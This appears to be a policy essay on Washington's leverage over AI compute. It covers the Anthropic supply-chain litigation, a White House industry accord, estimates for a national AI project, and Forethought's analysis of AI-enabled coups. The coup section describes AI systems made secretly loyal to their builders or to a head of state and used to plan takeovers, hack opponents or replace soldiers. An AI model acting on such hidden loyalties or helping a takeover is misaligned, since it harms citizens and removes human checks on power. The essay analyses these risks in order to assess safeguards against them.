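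The government relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged both in court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside the designation under one of them, which covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that it was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

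The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under this law by 2 to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that a company manipulates a model by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, that a contractor would now have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

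The difference between the two rulings matters for compute, even though the dispute was over a model's terms of use. The designation that Lin set aside required every military contractor to cut its commercial ties with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing, both hold Pentagon cloud contracts. If the Pentagon had enforced the ban literally, Anthropic could have lost access to most of its chips without any government seizure.

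The exclusion that survived covers only the department's systems and the work contractors do for it. Anthropic's compute kept growing, partly through the Memphis data centre it rents from SpaceX.

Washington therefore showed that it can punish an AI company severely, and perhaps that it can frighten others into accepting its terms. But it did not get Anthropic to comply, and excluding a company does not add that company's compute to the government's own.

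### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) describes it as the companies' commitment to police themselves. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

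Washington would probably have fallen short of half the world's AI compute even if the accord had given it command of every chip the signatories owned. Among the signatories, Google, Meta and xAI owned about 39 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which owned another 35 per cent, didn't sign.

On 4 October Trump confirmed Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as head of a new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). It is a task force with 120 days to write a report, due around the beginning of February 2027, although Trump had earlier said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the military.

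The Super Intelligence Force's charter calls for a review of AI risks and of how the government learns about incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The force is also meant to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. It won't run a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, and none of these accounts describes it as having any authority over the companies' chips.

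Its membership might matter more than its powers. One of its leaders is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who said after the appeal ruling that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command". Another is Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. His agency's view of competition law would matter if the companies pooled their compute.

### How large a national project could get

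Proposals for a single American AI project predate these events. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI its top recommendation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in "The Project," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that Washington would come to support the idea in about 2026 or 2027. There is no public sign that such a project has begun.

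In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated what such a project could achieve by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would start it, that private compute would be pooled, and that spending would reach the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme.

In one of their calculations, they suppose that the government spends about $244 billion a year for three years. That is about 0.8 per cent of American GDP, the share that NASA cost at the peak of Apollo. They also suppose that 80 per cent of the money goes on hardware and that a dollar buys 30 per cent more computing each year. If the resulting chips ran for 100 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

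Berg and Ho's other calculation starts from Nvidia's revenue. If the trend continued and the United States kept its share of the chips, it would have about 27 million H100e by the end of 2027. Berg and Ho estimate that these chips could perform 3 × 10²⁹ operations in a 100-day run. At the same 40 per cent of the H100's 8-bit speed, however, they would perform only 1.8 × 10²⁹, which is closer to the paper's headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹. A run of the headline size would be about 500 times the largest training run known in mid-2025.

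Berg and Ho's hardware estimate already looks too low. If the world's stock reaches 50 million H100e at the end of 2026 and 74 per cent of it is in the United States, the country will have 37 million H100e a year earlier than they expected it to have 27 million. A project with 27 million H100e would hold 54 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026, but less than a quarter a year later if the stock grew another 2.5-fold. A national project could therefore be far larger than any earlier training run and still fall well short of a majority.

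Pooling the companies' compute would help even without new spending. Berg and Ho estimate that it would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year. That multiple is roughly in line with figures for late 2025, when the five leading labs together used about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone, and all the American-owned compute in operation came to roughly seven times OpenAI's.

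### What pooling would take

Pooling compute for an AI workforce would be fairly easy technically. Each copy of a model runs on a small group of chips, so copies in Tennessee and Texas don't need a fast connection to each other. The government would have to send the model to every site and adapt it to Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic already uses all three, so a single organisation can manage it.

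Combining the same sites for one training run is much harder. The chips have to exchange results throughout the run, so slow links between distant sites delay the whole run. Software tuned for one chip design also has to be rewritten for another. Building everything in one place would avoid the slow links but require an enormous supply of power.

Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, which they think gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply. Their estimate is probably too low. They reduce the power by 60 per cent because the chips would run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, but a chip waiting for data still draws much of its full power. Without that reduction, the project would need 18.5 gigawatts.

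They also assume that the government could use the Defense Production Act to requisition electricity from nearby plants, but the Act's general power to requisition property expired in 1953. Section 101(c) still lets the president prioritize orders that increase domestic energy supplies, if he makes certain findings. That could move the project's turbine orders ahead of other customers' orders.

Time is another constraint. Developers usually make smaller trial runs before a very large one, and Berg and Ho acknowledge that these runs have to happen in sequence. They also note that a war over Taiwan might prompt a national project, and such a war could cut off the project's supply of chips.

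OpenAI's users, other businesses and government agencies already depend on the same cloud companies. These customers would have little legal recourse if the government took the compute, because Section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects a company from damages if it breaks a contract to comply with an order under the Act. But they would notice very quickly. A president might be able to take 5 per cent of the country's AI compute in secret, but taking 63 per cent would mean slowing or shutting down services that a large part of the population uses.

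### One Western project or several

In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought ask whether such a project would be desirable. They compare one project with several on racing, security and the concentration of power. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

The strongest argument for a single project is that it could reduce racing between American companies. Companies that fear losing to each other have a reason to cut corners on safety, and a merged project could slow down without falling behind a domestic rival. But the Chinese government would probably see the merger as a bid for military dominance and speed up its own work. How much this matters depends on the size of the American lead. With seven to nine times as much compute as China, American developers may already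 have some room to slow down if they can agree to do so.

Security is harder to judge. A single project would have fewer copies of the most valuable models to protect, and it could count on help from the intelligence agencies. It would also be the world's most attractive target for spies. The government could also help several companies with their security without merging them.

The concentration of power is a strong argument against merging. When there are several developers, staff who object to what one of them is doing can leave for another, customers can switch, and outsiders can compare the systems and notice if one behaves strangely. A single project would remove these checks just as its leaders gained control of the most capable AI. Congress could write new checks into the law that created the project, but it would be designing them in a hurry, and much of the project's work would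 be secret.

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralising would be a mistake, mainly for this reason. That seems right unless the American lead is small. If China were a few months behind, the extra year that Berg and Ho expect from pooling would make the case for merging much stronger.

### What a coup would need

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* is about who commands AI systems inside a country, and none of its main routes to a coup requires a particular share of the world's compute. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone who builds those systems could secretly make them loyal to himself. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a takeover, hack its opponents or design weapons.

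Replacing a military's personnel with AI could take fairly little compute. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty. If one H100e can run one AI worker as capable as a person, replacing all of them would take 1.3 million H100e, or less than 3 per cent of a world stock of 50 million. That assumption is optimistic about AI, and many of the jobs also require a physical body. Still, a president who could rely on loyal AI systems throughout the armed forces wouldn't need most of the world's compute.

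A larger share of compute matters more when opponents have capable AI of their own, because it gives the plotters more AI workers with which to outthink rival companies, courts and other parts of the government. Even then, Google's chips would do little to stop an army that had already joined the plotters. Dividing compute among companies protects best against a plot inside one of them, and much less against a plot by people who already command the military.

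This is why the Anthropic dispute also matters to the risk of a coup. A developer that trains its model to refuse certain orders can obstruct a president who wants to use AI against his own citizens. But the developer's management could also build in restrictions that serve itself, and the appeal judges have some reason to worry that a defence system might fail when needed. Neither "any lawful use" nor a private company's veto is a satisfactory safeguard. Limits that Congress writes into law and that outside inspectors can check in the models themselves would be better.

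A national majority matters most after a coup has succeeded. The legal obstacles to pooling the companies' compute depend on courts that the government obeys and a Congress that controls spending. A ruler who had removed both constraints could order the companies to hand over their data centres, which would put roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute under one command. Because this majority would come about only after the coup, it could not serve as a warning of one.
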